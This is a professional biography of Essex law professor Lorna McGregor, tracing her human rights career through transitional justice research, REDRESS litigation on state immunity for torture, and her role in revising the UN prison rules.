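# Lorna McGregor: a professional biography, from human rights practice to the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project

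## Legal education, first posts and the career in outline

Lorna McGregor is a Scottish lawyer and a professor at the University of Essex. She specialises in international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of individuals. Before joining Essex in 2010, she worked in human rights practice in Sri Lanka, at the International Bar Association and, in two posts, at REDRESS, a London-based organisation that seeks justice and reparation for torture survivors. Since 2015 she has directed the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project (HRBDT), an Essex research project on how digital technology and artificial intelligence affect human rights.

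The dates of the Essex posts below come mainly from *Professor Lorna McGregor*, a University of Essex staff profile. The dates for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the equality body for Great Britain, come from *Lorna McGregor*, an author page on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The record before 2010 is less complete.

| Years | Position or degree |
|---|---|
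| 2001 | LLB, University of Edinburgh |
| 2002–03 | LLM, Harvard Law School |
| 2003–04 | Henigson Fellow in Sri Lanka, with a post at the International Centre for Ethnic Studies |
| 2005 (year of the project's report) | State Immunity Project Coordinator, REDRESS |
| No published dates | Programme Lawyer, International Bar Association |
| Before October 2010 | International Legal Adviser, REDRESS |
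| October 2010 to present | Essex Law School |
| 2013–19 | Director, Human Rights Centre, Essex |
| 2015–19 | Commissioner, EHRC |
| October 2015 to present | Director, HRBDT |
| April 2023 to present | Deputy Dean (External Relations), Essex Law School |

### International human rights law and the right to a remedy

States owe the duties in human rights law. Even when a company or an armed group does the harm, the legal question is usually what the state did to prevent it or respond to it. Respecting a right means the state's own officials don't violate it, so police may not torture a suspect. Protecting it means acting against harm by others, and fulfilling it means building what the right needs in practice, such as working courts or clinics. McGregor applied this scheme to Covid-19 in a post that appears on her author page (*Lorna McGregor*) at the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, writing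 that the pandemic engaged the whole range of state duties, beginning with the protection of life and health.

Someone with a human rights complaint against a state must normally try that state's courts first. If that fails, they may be able to complain to one of the United Nations' committees of independent experts, which has one for each of its main human rights treaties. The Human Rights Committee supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the Committee against Torture supervises the Convention against Torture. Other committees cover subjects such as racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and disability. A committee can consider an individual's complaint only if the state has accepted the procedure, and its findings do not bind the state as a court judgment would.

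Regional courts can give binding judgments, as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does on complaints from individuals. The Americas and Africa each have a commission and a court, though individuals often have to go through the commission to reach the court. Asia has neither, so when McGregor worked in Sri Lanka, a torture survivor there could write to the Human Rights Committee but had no regional court to turn to.

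The right to a remedy is the right of a person who has suffered a human rights violation to have the claim heard and to obtain redress. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy even where the violator acted in an official capacity. They must also have a competent authority decide the claim and enforce any remedy it grants. The Convention against Torture is more specific about redress, requiring that victims have an enforceable right to fair and adequate compensation, including the means for as full a rehabilitation as possible. Guidelines that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 extend redress beyond money to restoring what the victim lost, publicly acknowledging the facts, and making reforms to keep the violation from happening again. A state can therefore fail a victim if it hears the claim but provides no redress, or if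 it pays compensation without publicly acknowledging what happened.

### Edinburgh, Harvard and New York

McGregor took a first-class undergraduate law degree (LLB) at Edinburgh. In *Lorna McGregor, 2002*, a short recollection for the Kennedy scholars' website, she dates her graduation to 2001 and her one-year master's degree in law (LLM) at Harvard to 2002–03. She writes that she valued the chance to combine theory with practice at Harvard, where the law school's Human Rights Program let students work on live human rights projects alongside their courses.

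She went there on a Kennedy Scholarship, part of Britain's living memorial to President Kennedy. The scholarships send British students to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the first scholars left for the United States in 1966, according to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Introducing the Kennedy Scholars for 2026–27* (2026). The trustees look for originality of mind and a commitment to public service as well as good marks, according to Legal Cheek's *Blogger is first Open University student to bag Harvard Law School scholarship*.

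After her Harvard degree, McGregor held a Henigson Fellowship, which was a job placement. The Essex profile mentions it alongside the degree, which makes it look like a second scholarship for the same year. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Program uses the fellowship to start young lawyers on human rights careers by placing them with organisations that work under difficult conditions. The programme's list, *Henigson Fellows*, puts McGregor in the 2003–04 group, working on transitional justice and the peace process in Sri Lanka.

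McGregor had been admitted as an attorney in New York State by 2017, but the year is unclear. Her Essex profile mentions the admission without a date, as does *Lorna McGregor*, a 2017 biography on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Foreign-trained lawyers often qualify for the New York bar examination by taking an American LLM, so a date not long after 2003 is plausible.

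### South Africa: amnesty in exchange for disclosure

McGregor's first subject was transitional justice, which means the trials, truth commissions, reparations and reforms through which a society deals with past mass abuses. The *American Journal of International Law* published her article on transitional justice in South Africa in January 2001, the year she graduated from Edinburgh's law school.

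South Africa was the obvious case to study. A stalemate between the apartheid government and the liberation movements had forced a negotiated transition, and the old regime's security forces still had influence and money. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission therefore took what Brankovic (2013), in *Accountability and National Reconciliation in South Africa*, describes as a middle course between Nuremberg-style prosecutions and the blanket amnesties of some other transitions. Perpetrators could apply individually for amnesty, which the Commission's Amnesty Committee would grant if the crime had a political motive and the applicant disclosed it fully.

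Amnesty protected a successful applicant from civil claims as well as prosecution, so the victim lost the ordinary means of seeking a remedy against that person. This was a serious loss. In exchange, the victim might learn what had happened, and the state undertook to handle reparations itself.

In *Individual Accountability in South Africa: Cultural Optimum or Political Façade?*, McGregor (2001) examined whether individual amnesty was the best available way to hold people to account for past wrongs and, separately, whether the Amnesty Committee had applied the scheme as the 1995 Act that created it required. She considered the political conditions and legal options of the time, the position of victims and perpetrators, and the Committee's most awkward decision, a general amnesty for thirty-seven leaders of the African National Congress. The scheme was justified only because each person told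 the truth about particular acts. A group amnesty without such disclosure looked very like the blanket amnesty that South Africa had set out to avoid, and a South African court set the decision aside in 1998.

The article appeared in a symposium on rebuilding states after civil conflict. The editors of the American Journal of International Law (2001) had asked how the international community could help with reconciliation, whether by restoring courts, addressing the memory of atrocity or opening economies to investment. McGregor later grew much more sceptical of outside help.

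### Sri Lanka and the critique of elite peace talks

McGregor worked on transitional justice in Sri Lanka at the International Centre for Ethnic Studies, where her title, according to ITU, was Project Coordinator. None of the biographies dates the post, but it very probably coincided with her Henigson fellowship in 2003–04, since she thanks both the fellowship and the Centre in *Beyond the Time and Space of Peace Talks* (McGregor, 2006). She later counted that year among her most formative for learning how human rights work in practice.

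McGregor's fellowship to study the peace process began after the talks had broken down. The war between the Sri Lankan government and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), who controlled much of the north and east, had killed some 64,000 people since 1983. A ceasefire in February 2002 led to six rounds of talks under Norwegian mediation. In April 2003, the LTTE walked out in protest at its exclusion from a donor conference in Washington. Neither the talks nor full-scale war resumed at once.

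The article criticises the way everyone had come to treat the talks as the whole peace process. The only parties to the talks were the government and the LTTE. Sri Lanka's President, who belonged to a rival party, had no seat, and neither did the JVP, a Sinhalese party that had led two armed uprisings, or the Tamil parties that opposed the LTTE's authoritarian rule. The leader of the main Muslim party attended only as a member of the government's delegation, although the LTTE had expelled some 90,000 Muslims from Jaffna in 1990 and the government could not be relied on to press Muslims' grievances against the LTTE.

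McGregor acknowledges that there were reasons to limit who took part in the negotiations. One was fear of "spoilers", groups that would wreck an agreement if given the chance. There were also less respectable reasons. The LTTE wanted no rival voice in its territory, and both sides were reluctant to accept a process that might examine their own abuses.

She argues that the method was self-defeating in dealing with spoilers. Secrecy led to rumours that nationalist politicians could campaign on, and the President and the JVP came to oppose a process that excluded them. People who supported peace but criticised the conduct of the talks were also treated as spoilers. The effect on human rights was worse. Violations fell overall during the ceasefire, but the LTTE continued to assassinate opponents and recruit children, and torture in government custody continued. Because the overriding aim was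 to keep the two parties talking, those involved in the talks had little reason to raise these abuses.

McGregor draws here on the Sri Lankan political scientist Jayadeva Uyangoda, who distinguishes negative peace, in which the shooting stops but the causes of the conflict remain, from positive peace, in which institutions change and communities begin to mend. Negative peace is defensible as a step towards something better, but Sri Lanka's talks had no plan for getting beyond it. The official announcement of peace also meant that families whose children the LTTE had just taken again went unheard.

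McGregor argues that an unconditional end to violations should be a central term of any settlement, not a bargaining chip, and that the process must include wider society as a partner. She extends her criticism to foreign governments and donors. She considers their involvement unavoidable and often useful, but says it moves decisions further from the people who will live with them unless those people gain a larger role at the same time.

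McGregor accepts that including more parties in the talks could make agreement harder, which matters if even a bad ceasefire is better than war. But she argues that narrow talks carry risks too, because two entrenched parties can keep a country in deadlock. She also acknowledges that Sri Lankan civil society was poorly placed to take on the role she wanted for it, after years of repression and of reacting to repeated crises.

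*Claiming the State*, published in the journal *Humanity*, recounts that the government formally abandoned the ceasefire in January 2008 and that the war ended in May 2009 with the military defeat of the LTTE. These events bore out the pessimism, but they give weaker support to the proposal to include more people in the talks. The LTTE left the talks because it had been excluded from a meeting. That was a dispute between the principal parties, and it is hard to see how adding other participants would have kept the LTTE there. The case for inclusion is strongest on the abuses, where leaving out the victims did visible harm even while the ceasefire held.

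### Reconciliation and "justice from below"

Another of McGregor's 2006 articles, *Reconciliation: I Know It When I See It*, starts from the fact that the first responses to mass atrocity were legal and aimed at punishing those responsible (McGregor, 2006). When punishment proved inadequate, policymakers added further goals, and reconciliation, an abstract notion, increasingly became the main one. The title echoes an American judge's well-known remark about obscenity, suggesting that here too people were relying on a standard they could not define.

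McGregor objects that nobody had worked out how reconciliation fits with an approach that began from human rights and law, and that reconciliation had brought new difficulties without settling the old ones. This matters for the right to a remedy because a government can pursue reconciliation for a whole society while asking a victim to give up a claim against someone. She thinks no single approach, including trials, should have priority, because the field is too young and untested for anyone to be sure what works. In her view, victims should have a range of options.

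Kieran McEvoy, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, had commented on drafts of the Sri Lanka article. Two years later he and McGregor edited *Transitional Justice from Below* (McEvoy and McGregor, 2008), which made the article's argument a general one. Its essays covered the role of grassroots activism in a field that had moved quickly from the margins of political science to international tribunals and official policy. A review in the *Law & Society Review*, also titled *Transitional Justice From Below*, summarises the book's criticism of justice "from above", which is that lawyers and outside institutions produce a thin account of what a society needs, and that this account can easily be reused from country to country because it treats post-conflict states as largely interchangeable. The reviewer thought the book timely, since the UN had already accepted that one model would not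 fit every country but had made only halting attempts at anything else.

The chapters that McEvoy and McGregor commissioned range from economic crimes, which Latin American truth commissions had tended to leave out, to social repair in Guatemalan communities. In his own chapter, McEvoy calls for "letting go of legalism". McGregor keeps her focus on law, treating international law as a "tiered process" that runs through the local, national and international levels. She was by then a practising international lawyer, and she stayed in the profession despite the book's criticism of legalism.

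### The International Bar Association

Some time in these years McGregor worked on the International Criminal Court as a Programme Lawyer at the International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers and bar associations. The Court is a permanent one in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. As of 2019 the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* described the programme's task as encouraging lawyers to engage with the Court's work and monitoring its fairness, including "equality of arms", the principle that the defence must have a proper chance to answer the prosecution. McGregor spent much of the time in East Africa. One of the Court's first investigations, opened in 2004, was in Uganda.

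No biography dates McGregor's post at the Bar Association. In her recollection for the Kennedy website, she puts REDRESS first and the Bar Association second, but she treats two REDRESS jobs as one. The University of Essex's *Human Rights Centre appoints new director* (2013) lists them separately, as State Immunity Project Coordinator and later International Adviser. She held the first in 2005, when REDRESS produced *Immunity v Accountability* (McGregor, 2005), the report she researched and wrote. The second came after the Bar Association, since a note about the two editors on The Portobello Bookshop's *Kieran McEvoy* page describes her as legal adviser at REDRESS and "previously" at the Bar Association. If that undated note was written for the 2008 book, as it probably was, the Bar Association post fell between the end of 2005 and the middle of 2008.

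## Work at REDRESS on state immunity and remedies for torture

McGregor's first job at REDRESS was as State Immunity Project Coordinator. Torture survivors who had reached Britain or another safe country sometimes tried to sue the government responsible, but judges usually rejected their claims because the defendant was a foreign state. In September 2004 REDRESS began a research project on this problem, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, and McGregor researched and wrote the project's report. REDRESS also held meetings at the European Union and the Council of Europe, ran a workshop in Berlin, and wrote to the Foreign Office about a new UN treaty on immunity.

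Her later post, as International Legal Adviser, was broader and included survivors' cases before UN treaty bodies and regional human rights commissions and courts. Organisations like REDRESS usually file in their own name, so it is hard to tell which cases she worked on. Her name does appear on one filing from 2010, in litigation that REDRESS had been following since her first post. She left for Essex in October 2010 and later joined REDRESS's Legal Advisory Council.

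### State immunity, officials' immunity and jus cogens

State immunity bars the courts of one state from hearing claims against another state, with certain exceptions. The usual justification is that states are equals and so have no authority to judge one another. A court that upholds immunity ends the case without deciding whether the claim is true. A further immunity protects a foreign state's property when a successful claimant tries to collect, so a survivor who won in court might still receive nothing.

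Immunity once covered everything a foreign state did. The first exception was for trade because, as McGregor explains, companies would have refused to sign contracts with states they could not sue. Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 makes immunity the general rule and lists exceptions, such as commercial dealings, but torture abroad is not among them.

Officials also have two kinds of immunity. Personal immunity protects a few people, such as serving heads of state and foreign ministers, because of the office they hold. Subject-matter immunity covers what any official does on the state's behalf, and it continues after the official leaves office. As Chile's former ruler, Augusto Pinochet could claim only subject-matter immunity, and in 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that it did not protect him from extradition on torture charges. The case was criminal and left open whether a survivor could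 sue a torturer for damages.

The ban on torture is a rule of jus cogens, which means that no state may depart from it by agreement and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. If the ban outranks ordinary rules, and state immunity is an ordinary rule, it seems that immunity must give way. The highest courts of Italy and Greece had reasoned this way in claims against Germany over crimes in the Second World War, although a later Greek ruling undid the Greek decision. The European Court of Human Rights had reached the opposite conclusion in 2001, when it rejected a complaint by Sulaiman Al-Adsani by nine votes to eight. The English courts had refused to hear his claim against Kuwait for torture.

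### The argument of *Immunity v Accountability*

The report came out in December 2005. McGregor starts from the absolute prohibition of torture, which almost no government disputes. The Convention against Torture defines torture as an act in which a public official takes part or acquiesces, and she infers that the state has to answer for it as well as the individual. She thinks cases against individuals are essential but rarely expose the policy behind the abuse. Her example is the American military trial of Charles Graner over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The prosecutors portrayed him as a sadistic ringleader, which drew attention away from wider allegations of torture by American troops.

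Her second premise is that survivors have a right to a remedy. Finding a court to provide one is difficult. The country where the torture happened, the obvious place to sue, may have an amnesty, judges whom the government controls, or police who would go after the survivor's family. Al-Adsani had little chance of a fair hearing in Kuwait. Claimants can also fail in countries with good courts. German judges had rejected claims by Italian and Greek victims of Nazi crimes because the claims fell outside the terms of Germany's compensation laws.

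International bodies fill only part of the gap because the UN committees have limited powers and Asia has no regional court. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states. A survivor's own government may take up the claim there, but it can refuse, and any compensation belongs to the government. McGregor noted that no state had ever brought such a case over torture. The remaining option is to sue in another country, often the one where the survivor now lives, but there the defendant pleads immunity.

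The last premise comes from the European Court of Human Rights. Access to a court is not an absolute right, but any restriction must be proportionate. It must not extinguish the underlying right, and any alternative forum must exist in practice. McGregor concludes from this that immunity should not block claims over serious international crimes whose prohibition is jus cogens. She describes this as a very limited exception.

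She also answers the objection that immunity is part of state sovereignty. Several leading scholars, including the international judge Rosalyn Higgins, regard immunity as an exception to a court's normal authority over its own territory. On that view, a state claiming immunity has to justify it. Her argument is also supported by the fact that states gave up immunity for commercial dealings without ceasing to be sovereign. Companies could insist on that change by refusing to do business, but survivors of torture don't have that bargaining power.

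These premises contain two arguments that would lead to different rules. One is that immunity is wrong because the survivor has nowhere else to go, which would let immunity stand whenever the survivor could get a fair hearing at home. The other is that immunity is wrong because the ban on torture is jus cogens, which would make the availability of another court irrelevant. McGregor uses both, and her recommendations follow the broader one. She is more cautious in the introduction than in the summary, and says there that she is not trying to settle how the competing interests should be balanced.

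The first of the report's three main recommendations was for national laws that expressly deny immunity for serious international crimes. McGregor would have preferred states to agree on this together, for instance through the European Union, so that no government had to go first. In Britain, REDRESS was already promoting a Redress for Torture Bill, introduced by an MP in 1999, that would have amended the 1978 Act.

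The second concerned the UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, which had opened for signature that January. REDRESS opposed ratifying it without an extra protocol to exclude serious international crimes. The treaty covered civil claims but not criminal proceedings, and McGregor objected that this would treat survivors differently for no good reason. In many European countries a victim can claim damages within a criminal trial, where immunity would be unlikely to apply, but an English claimant has to bring a separate civil case, which the treaty would bar.

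REDRESS also wanted the UN Committee against Torture to issue a general comment, or formal interpretation, on the Convention's article about compensation. The Committee did so in 2012. It said that the duty to provide redress extends to victims harmed outside a state's territory, and it criticised grants of immunity for torture that violate international law. It did not specify which grants do so, and general comments are not binding.

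### Jones v Saudi Arabia

A court case tested the argument within six months. Ron Jones said that Saudi officials had tortured him between March and May 2001, and in 2002 he sued the Saudi Ministry of Interior and a lieutenant colonel in the High Court in London. Three other men, Mitchell, Sampson and Walker, brought a similar claim against four officials. Medical reports appeared to support the men's allegations. Saudi Arabia denied them, and no English court investigated the facts.

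In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that Saudi Arabia was immune but that its officials were not automatically immune. Both sides appealed against the parts they had lost. REDRESS, Amnesty International, Interights and Justice made joint written submissions supporting the claimants. Their barristers included Keir Starmer, later Britain's prime minister. The British government intervened in support of Saudi Arabia.

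The House of Lords decided *Jones v. Ministry of Interior for the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* on 14 June 2006, and the claimants lost completely. Lord Bingham approached the case much as McGregor's report had, by asking whether immunity was a disproportionate restriction on access to a court. He doubted that there was any restriction, since a state cannot deny access to its courts where it has no jurisdiction over the state being sued. But he proceeded as if there were one, and set out four arguments for immunity that he found "cumulatively irresistible".

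The first was that jus cogens does not override every other rule. In 2002 the International Court of Justice had upheld the immunity of a serving foreign minister accused of crimes against humanity, which are also subject to a jus cogens prohibition. To explain why, Bingham quoted the barrister Hazel Fox, a leading authority on the subject, who wrote that immunity is a procedural rule and does not contradict the ban on torture but "merely diverts any breach of it to a different method of settlement". Fox had sat on the advisory committee for McGregor's report, whose members did not necessarily share its views.

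Bingham then held that the compensation article of the Convention against Torture requires a state to let victims sue over torture committed in territory under its jurisdiction, but does not require it to hear claims over torture committed elsewhere. The United States had stated this interpretation when it accepted the treaty, and no other state had objected. The treaty also has detailed rules for prosecuting torture committed abroad, so its drafters could have written similar rules for civil claims if they had wanted to.

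Bingham's third argument relied on the UN immunity treaty that REDRESS opposed. The treaty was not in force, but he thought it the best available evidence of what states believed the law to be. A working group had considered an exception for torture in 1999, and states had not agreed on one. Finally, he found no evidence that states recognised a duty to hear civil claims over jus cogens violations wherever they took place. The lack of evidence counted against the claimants because immunity was the established rule and they had to prove an exception.

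In the third argument, at paragraph 26 of the opinion (27 in the legal database BAILII), Bingham cited McGregor's 2006 article "State Immunity and Jus Cogens", published in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*. He grouped it with an article by Christopher Keith Hall, another critic of the treaty. Both writers opposed ratification without a protocol on human rights, but according to Bingham they accepted that the law was "in a state of flux" and did not suggest that states had reached a consensus on an exception. He thought their position might one day become the law but was not yet the law.

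Bingham used McGregor's candour about the state of the law as evidence against the change she wanted. His first argument is weaker than his third and fourth. The 2002 ruling concerned a foreign minister's personal immunity, which lasted only while he held office. It shows that jus cogens does not defeat every immunity, but not that a state should keep its own permanently. But beyond the Italian decision, the claimants had little evidence of what states had actually agreed to, and Bingham dismissed that decision with the remark that one swallow does not make a rule of international law.

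The House of Lords also reversed the Court of Appeal on the officials' immunity. Bingham reasoned that a state can act only through people, so a claimant who could sue those people would get around the state's immunity. He also pointed out that the claimants had to show that the torture was official to bring themselves within the Convention against Torture, but had to argue that it was not official to defeat the plea of immunity.

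In *Torture and State Immunity*, published in the *European Journal of International Law*, McGregor (2007) argued that torture survivors very often have nowhere else to go when immunity blocks their case, contrary to the claim that immunity only sends the case elsewhere. The courts of the accused state are usually closed to them, and a government's freedom to raise a citizen's complaint through diplomatic channels is not a substitute for a hearing. In those conditions, she argued, immunity contributes to impunity and may even amount to it. She added that judges were relying on an idea of sovereignty dating from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 without considering how that idea had since changed.

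This seems accurate as a description of what happens to survivors. Al-Adsani still had no remedy in 2010. But it does not refute the legal claim that immunity is procedural, because a judge could agree that the diversion leaves survivors without a remedy and still hold that existing law requires it.

### From London to Strasbourg

Jones and the other three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Britain had denied them access to a court. In January 2010 the court allowed REDRESS, Amnesty International, INTERIGHTS and JUSTICE to intervene, and its registrar wrote to McGregor at REDRESS about this. Her name comes first among the signatories of the four organisations' *Written Comments*, though a colleague signed for her. With four organisations involved, it is impossible to say how much of the text she wrote.

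The organisations commented only on the officials' immunity. They took no position on the immunity of Saudi Arabia itself, probably because the same court had ruled against Al-Adsani on that question and one English court had already distinguished the officials from the state in the claimants' favour. McGregor had taken a broader position in 2005, when she wrote that cases against individuals could not replace the accountability of the state. The organisations now stressed that a judgment against an official would bind only that person and could not be enforced against the state's assets.

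According to REDRESS, Amnesty International, INTERIGHTS and JUSTICE, subject-matter immunity covers acts for which only the state, not the official, is responsible. Torture is different because international law also holds the torturer personally responsible, so officials cannot use this immunity against a prosecution for torture. The organisations saw no reason to treat a claim for damages differently. Many European courts already heard damages claims as part of criminal cases. In 2005 a French court convicted Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian, in his absence of torture and awarded reparation to victims who had joined the criminal case.

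They also tried to show that the four men had no alternative. Saudi law did not define torture, and the Saudi court that handled complaints against public bodies could not hear claims about acts of "sovereignty", a term the law left undefined. The men also could not compel the British government to take up their case.

In *Jones and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that there had been no violation. McGregor had been at Essex for more than three years by then. The court followed its Al-Adsani ruling on the claim against Saudi Arabia. It also accepted that a state's immunity generally extends to the officials who act for it, because otherwise a claimant could always sue the individual instead. It acknowledged some emerging support for an exception in torture cases and said that states should keep the matter under review. A commentary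 on the law website Just Security called the result absurd because a treaty meant to eliminate state torture had been used to support a plea of immunity for it.

### Germany v Italy and the law since 2012

Two years before the Strasbourg judgment, the International Court of Justice had ruled on the immunity of states themselves. Germany had brought a case against Italy because Italian courts were allowing victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres to sue Germany. On 3 February 2012 the court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. According to the judgment's official summary, which the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor reproduces, there is no conflict between jus cogens and state immunity, because breaking a jus cogens rule does not affect immunity. The summary also records that the court rejected Italy's "last resort" argument, that the victims had no other remedy, because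 immunity does not depend on whether one exists.

That ruling defeated both arguments in the 2005 report, at least as statements of existing law. It also directly answered McGregor's 2007 article, since the court was willing to uphold immunity even if diverting claims elsewhere produced no remedy. One of the dissenters, the Brazilian judge Cançado Trindade, rejected the majority's division between procedure and substance in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*. He argued that procedure exists to do justice and that states never created the privilege of immunity to cover up atrocities. He thought the crimes and the impunity of those responsible, rather than victims' lawsuits, unsettled the international order.

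The University of Essex says that the International Court of Justice has cited McGregor's research. If the citation exists, it is more likely to be in an individual judge's opinion than in a judgment of the whole court, because the court's judgments seldom cite academic writing. An individual opinion carries much less authority. The House of Lords, by contrast, cited her in the leading opinion of a case, although that opinion rejected her argument.

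McGregor responded to the 2012 ruling with a 2013 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, "State Immunity and Human Rights: Is There a Future after Germany v. Italy?" The answer was uncertain because customary international law changes when states start to behave differently and others accept it. A state therefore has to break the old rule first, and the court had just found Italy in breach for doing that. McMenamin, in *State Immunity Before the International Court of Justice*, thought the decision was likely to "ossify" the law.

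It has not done so entirely. In October 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling inside Italy because the constitution guarantees victims of such crimes access to a judge, and Italian claims against Germany resumed. In 2023 an appeal court in Seoul ordered Japan to compensate women whom its forces had held in sexual slavery during the Second World War. But these courts were dealing with crimes committed at least partly on their own territory, so their decisions are less useful to someone in Jones's position. The United States lets its nationals sue over torture abroad, but only if its government has designated the defendant state a sponsor of terrorism.

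Even when state immunity does not bar a claim, a torture survivor may find that no foreign court has jurisdiction. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by a man who said he had been tortured in Tunisia and wanted to sue in Switzerland, where he had settled. The court found that neither customary international law nor the Convention against Torture required Swiss courts to hear such a claim.

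British law still has no exception to state immunity for torture abroad. The 1978 Act lifts immunity for injuries caused by an act in the United Kingdom, and a High Court judge has applied this to dissidents in Britain who accused foreign governments of infecting their devices with spyware. The University of Birmingham's *State Immunity and Statutory Exceptions* discusses the judge's reasoning, including a hypothetical case in which foreign agents poison a dissident's tea in a London hotel. The judge was prepared to follow the Act even if that put Britain in breach of international law. On this approach the dissident's family could sue, but the Act would still bar a claim if the agents had tortured the dissident in a prison in their own country.

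## The move to Essex, the Human Rights Centre and public appointments

McGregor joined the law school at Essex in October 2010, while the Strasbourg case was still pending. The school had a policy of hiring people from practice at the time. The University of Essex's *Impact template (REF3a)*, written for the 2014 national assessment of British universities' research, gives her as an example of this policy and mentions that she was still working on REDRESS cases. It also lists submissions that she and her colleague Clara Sandoval made for REDRESS to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, asking the court to take a broader view of reparations and of who counts as a victim.

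McGregor directed the LLM in International Human Rights Law and then the Human Rights Centre, one of the oldest academic centres of its kind. Her University of Essex staff profile lists her as director of the Centre from 1 January 2013 to 30 December 2019. However, the university announced on 25 April 2013 that she was replacing Geoff Gilbert, who had been interim director since January. The announcement is the better guide to when she took over, since it dates from that spring. The January date may be the formal start of her term. She was on study leave in 2017, according to ITU, but kept the title of director.

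When she was appointed, McGregor said that theory and practice were inextricably linked at Essex and that she was proud to follow an earlier director, the late Kevin Boyle. Her research in these years was closely related to her earlier casework. A 2014 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*, for instance, was about how the legal definition of torture applies to human traffickers, who are usually private criminals rather than public officials.

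### The Cassese Prize and promotion to professor

The *Journal of International Criminal Justice* named its prize after Antonio Cassese, the Italian judge who founded the journal and was the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the University of Essex, the journal awards €15,000 every two years for its most original and innovative paper. Shortlisted authors must also submit a proposal for further research or a publication.

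McGregor reached the shortlist with a paper on foreign state immunity, almost certainly *State Immunity and Human Rights* (McGregor, 2013), her response to Germany v. Italy. The journal commended her "ambitious, integrative approach" to justice for victims. In 2016 it published her article "An Integrated System of National and International Remedies for Crimes under International Law", which may well have grown out of her proposal.

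ITU and The Conversation date the prize to 2015, but the University of Essex's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* gives 2016. McGregor was still a Reader, the rank below professor, in late January 2015, and the university's notice of the award calls her Professor McGregor. She therefore became a professor in 2015 or 2016, and in 2015 if the earlier date for the prize is right.

### Revising the UN's prison rules

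The UN's Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners date from 1955. Prison services, inspectors and courts use them as a basic measure of decent treatment, though the rules don't bind states as a treaty does. In a guide to the revised version, Penal Reform International (2018) put the world's prison population at more than 10.2 million, with about a third awaiting trial.

Parts of the 1955 text had become outdated, and in December 2010 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of government experts to consider a revision. *The process of Review of the UN Standard Minimum Rules* (2015), a joint briefing by Penal Reform International, Amnesty International and other organisations, describes the negotiations that followed. At their first meeting, in Vienna in early 2012, the governments decided to redraft only the most outdated rules and agreed that no change should lower an existing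 standard. They chose nine areas for revision, including health care, discipline, deaths in custody and access to lawyers.

From 2012 to 2015 McGregor co-chaired a separate group of academics and practitioners that sent proposals to these talks. Penal Reform International and a detention programme at Essex first brought experts together at the university in October 2012, according to the Irish Penal Reform Trust's *UN conducts review of Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2013). Their conclusions, now known as the first Essex Paper, went to the governments before a meeting in Buenos Aires that December, which McGregor attended as an independent expert. The second Essex Paper followed in March 2014, days before the governments met again in Vienna.

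*Essex paper 3* (2017), by Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre, recounts that the papers suggested wording for revised rules and gave reasons for each change. The group based its suggestions on existing human rights and criminal justice standards. This was a sensible way to approach governments negotiating by consensus, because a state would find it awkward to oppose a standard it had accepted elsewhere.

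The first paper also covered prison labour and the children of imprisoned parents, which were outside the nine official areas. The final text has new provisions on both. A child may stay in prison with a parent only if that is in the child's best interests, and staff must never treat the child as a prisoner. The text also prohibits holding prisoners in slavery and making them work for the private benefit of prison staff.

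At Cape Town in March 2015, experts from 41 states reached consensus on all the rules under revision. They proposed naming the new version after Nelson Mandela, and the General Assembly adopted it on 17 December 2015. Some of the main changes were these:

| Subject | 1955 rules | Nelson Mandela Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary confinement | Allowed as a punishment if a doctor certified the prisoner fit for it | A last resort, and never for more than 15 days in a row |
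| Cutting a prisoner's food | Allowed as a punishment on the same condition | Prohibited as a punishment |
| Prison doctors | Certified prisoners fit for punishment | Have no part in imposing punishment |
| Deaths in custody | Prison tells the family | Prison must also report to an authority independent of it |
| Inspection | By inspectors whom the authorities appoint | Also by a body independent of the prison service |

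The rule on deaths is close to McGregor's earlier work, because a family can hardly claim a remedy if the prison gives the only account of what happened.

The University of Essex calls the papers "heavily influential". The governments took note of the first paper at Buenos Aires, but it was one of many submissions. Forty-one states sent their own contributions to that meeting. In *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners*, UNODC, the UN office that ran the review, lists others from the UN's torture prevention body, Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union and a network of psychiatric survivors. Andrew Coyle, another Essex professor, had also helped UNODC with its own background paper. Juan Méndez, the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, had already called for the 15-day limit on solitary confinement in 2011.

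The university also has a financial reason to stress its influence. It submitted a case study, *Closing Protection Gaps for Prisoners*, to REF 2021, the national research assessment, which rewards evidence that research has changed something outside universities. The papers probably helped by giving governments wording they could use at the right moments, but there is little basis for crediting particular rules to them.

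McGregor's group met again in April 2016 to work out how prisons should apply the new rules. She and Andrea Huber of Penal Reform International signed the resulting guidance, the third Essex Paper. The rules begin by requiring respect for prisoners' dignity, and the group wanted prison managers to treat this as a list of practical duties, including giving every prisoner a separate bed, adequate food, and drinking water whenever needed. The guidance quotes Méndez's view that humane treatment cannot depend on how much money a state has. This standard is hard for a poor country with crowded prisons to meet, and the rules provide no funding.

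### Detention and its alternatives

McGregor's book *Detention and Its Alternatives under International Law*, which Oxford University Press published in 2023, is about the wider subject of whether a state should detain people at all. The Nelson Mandela Rules mostly don't cover this, since they govern how a state treats people it has already detained.

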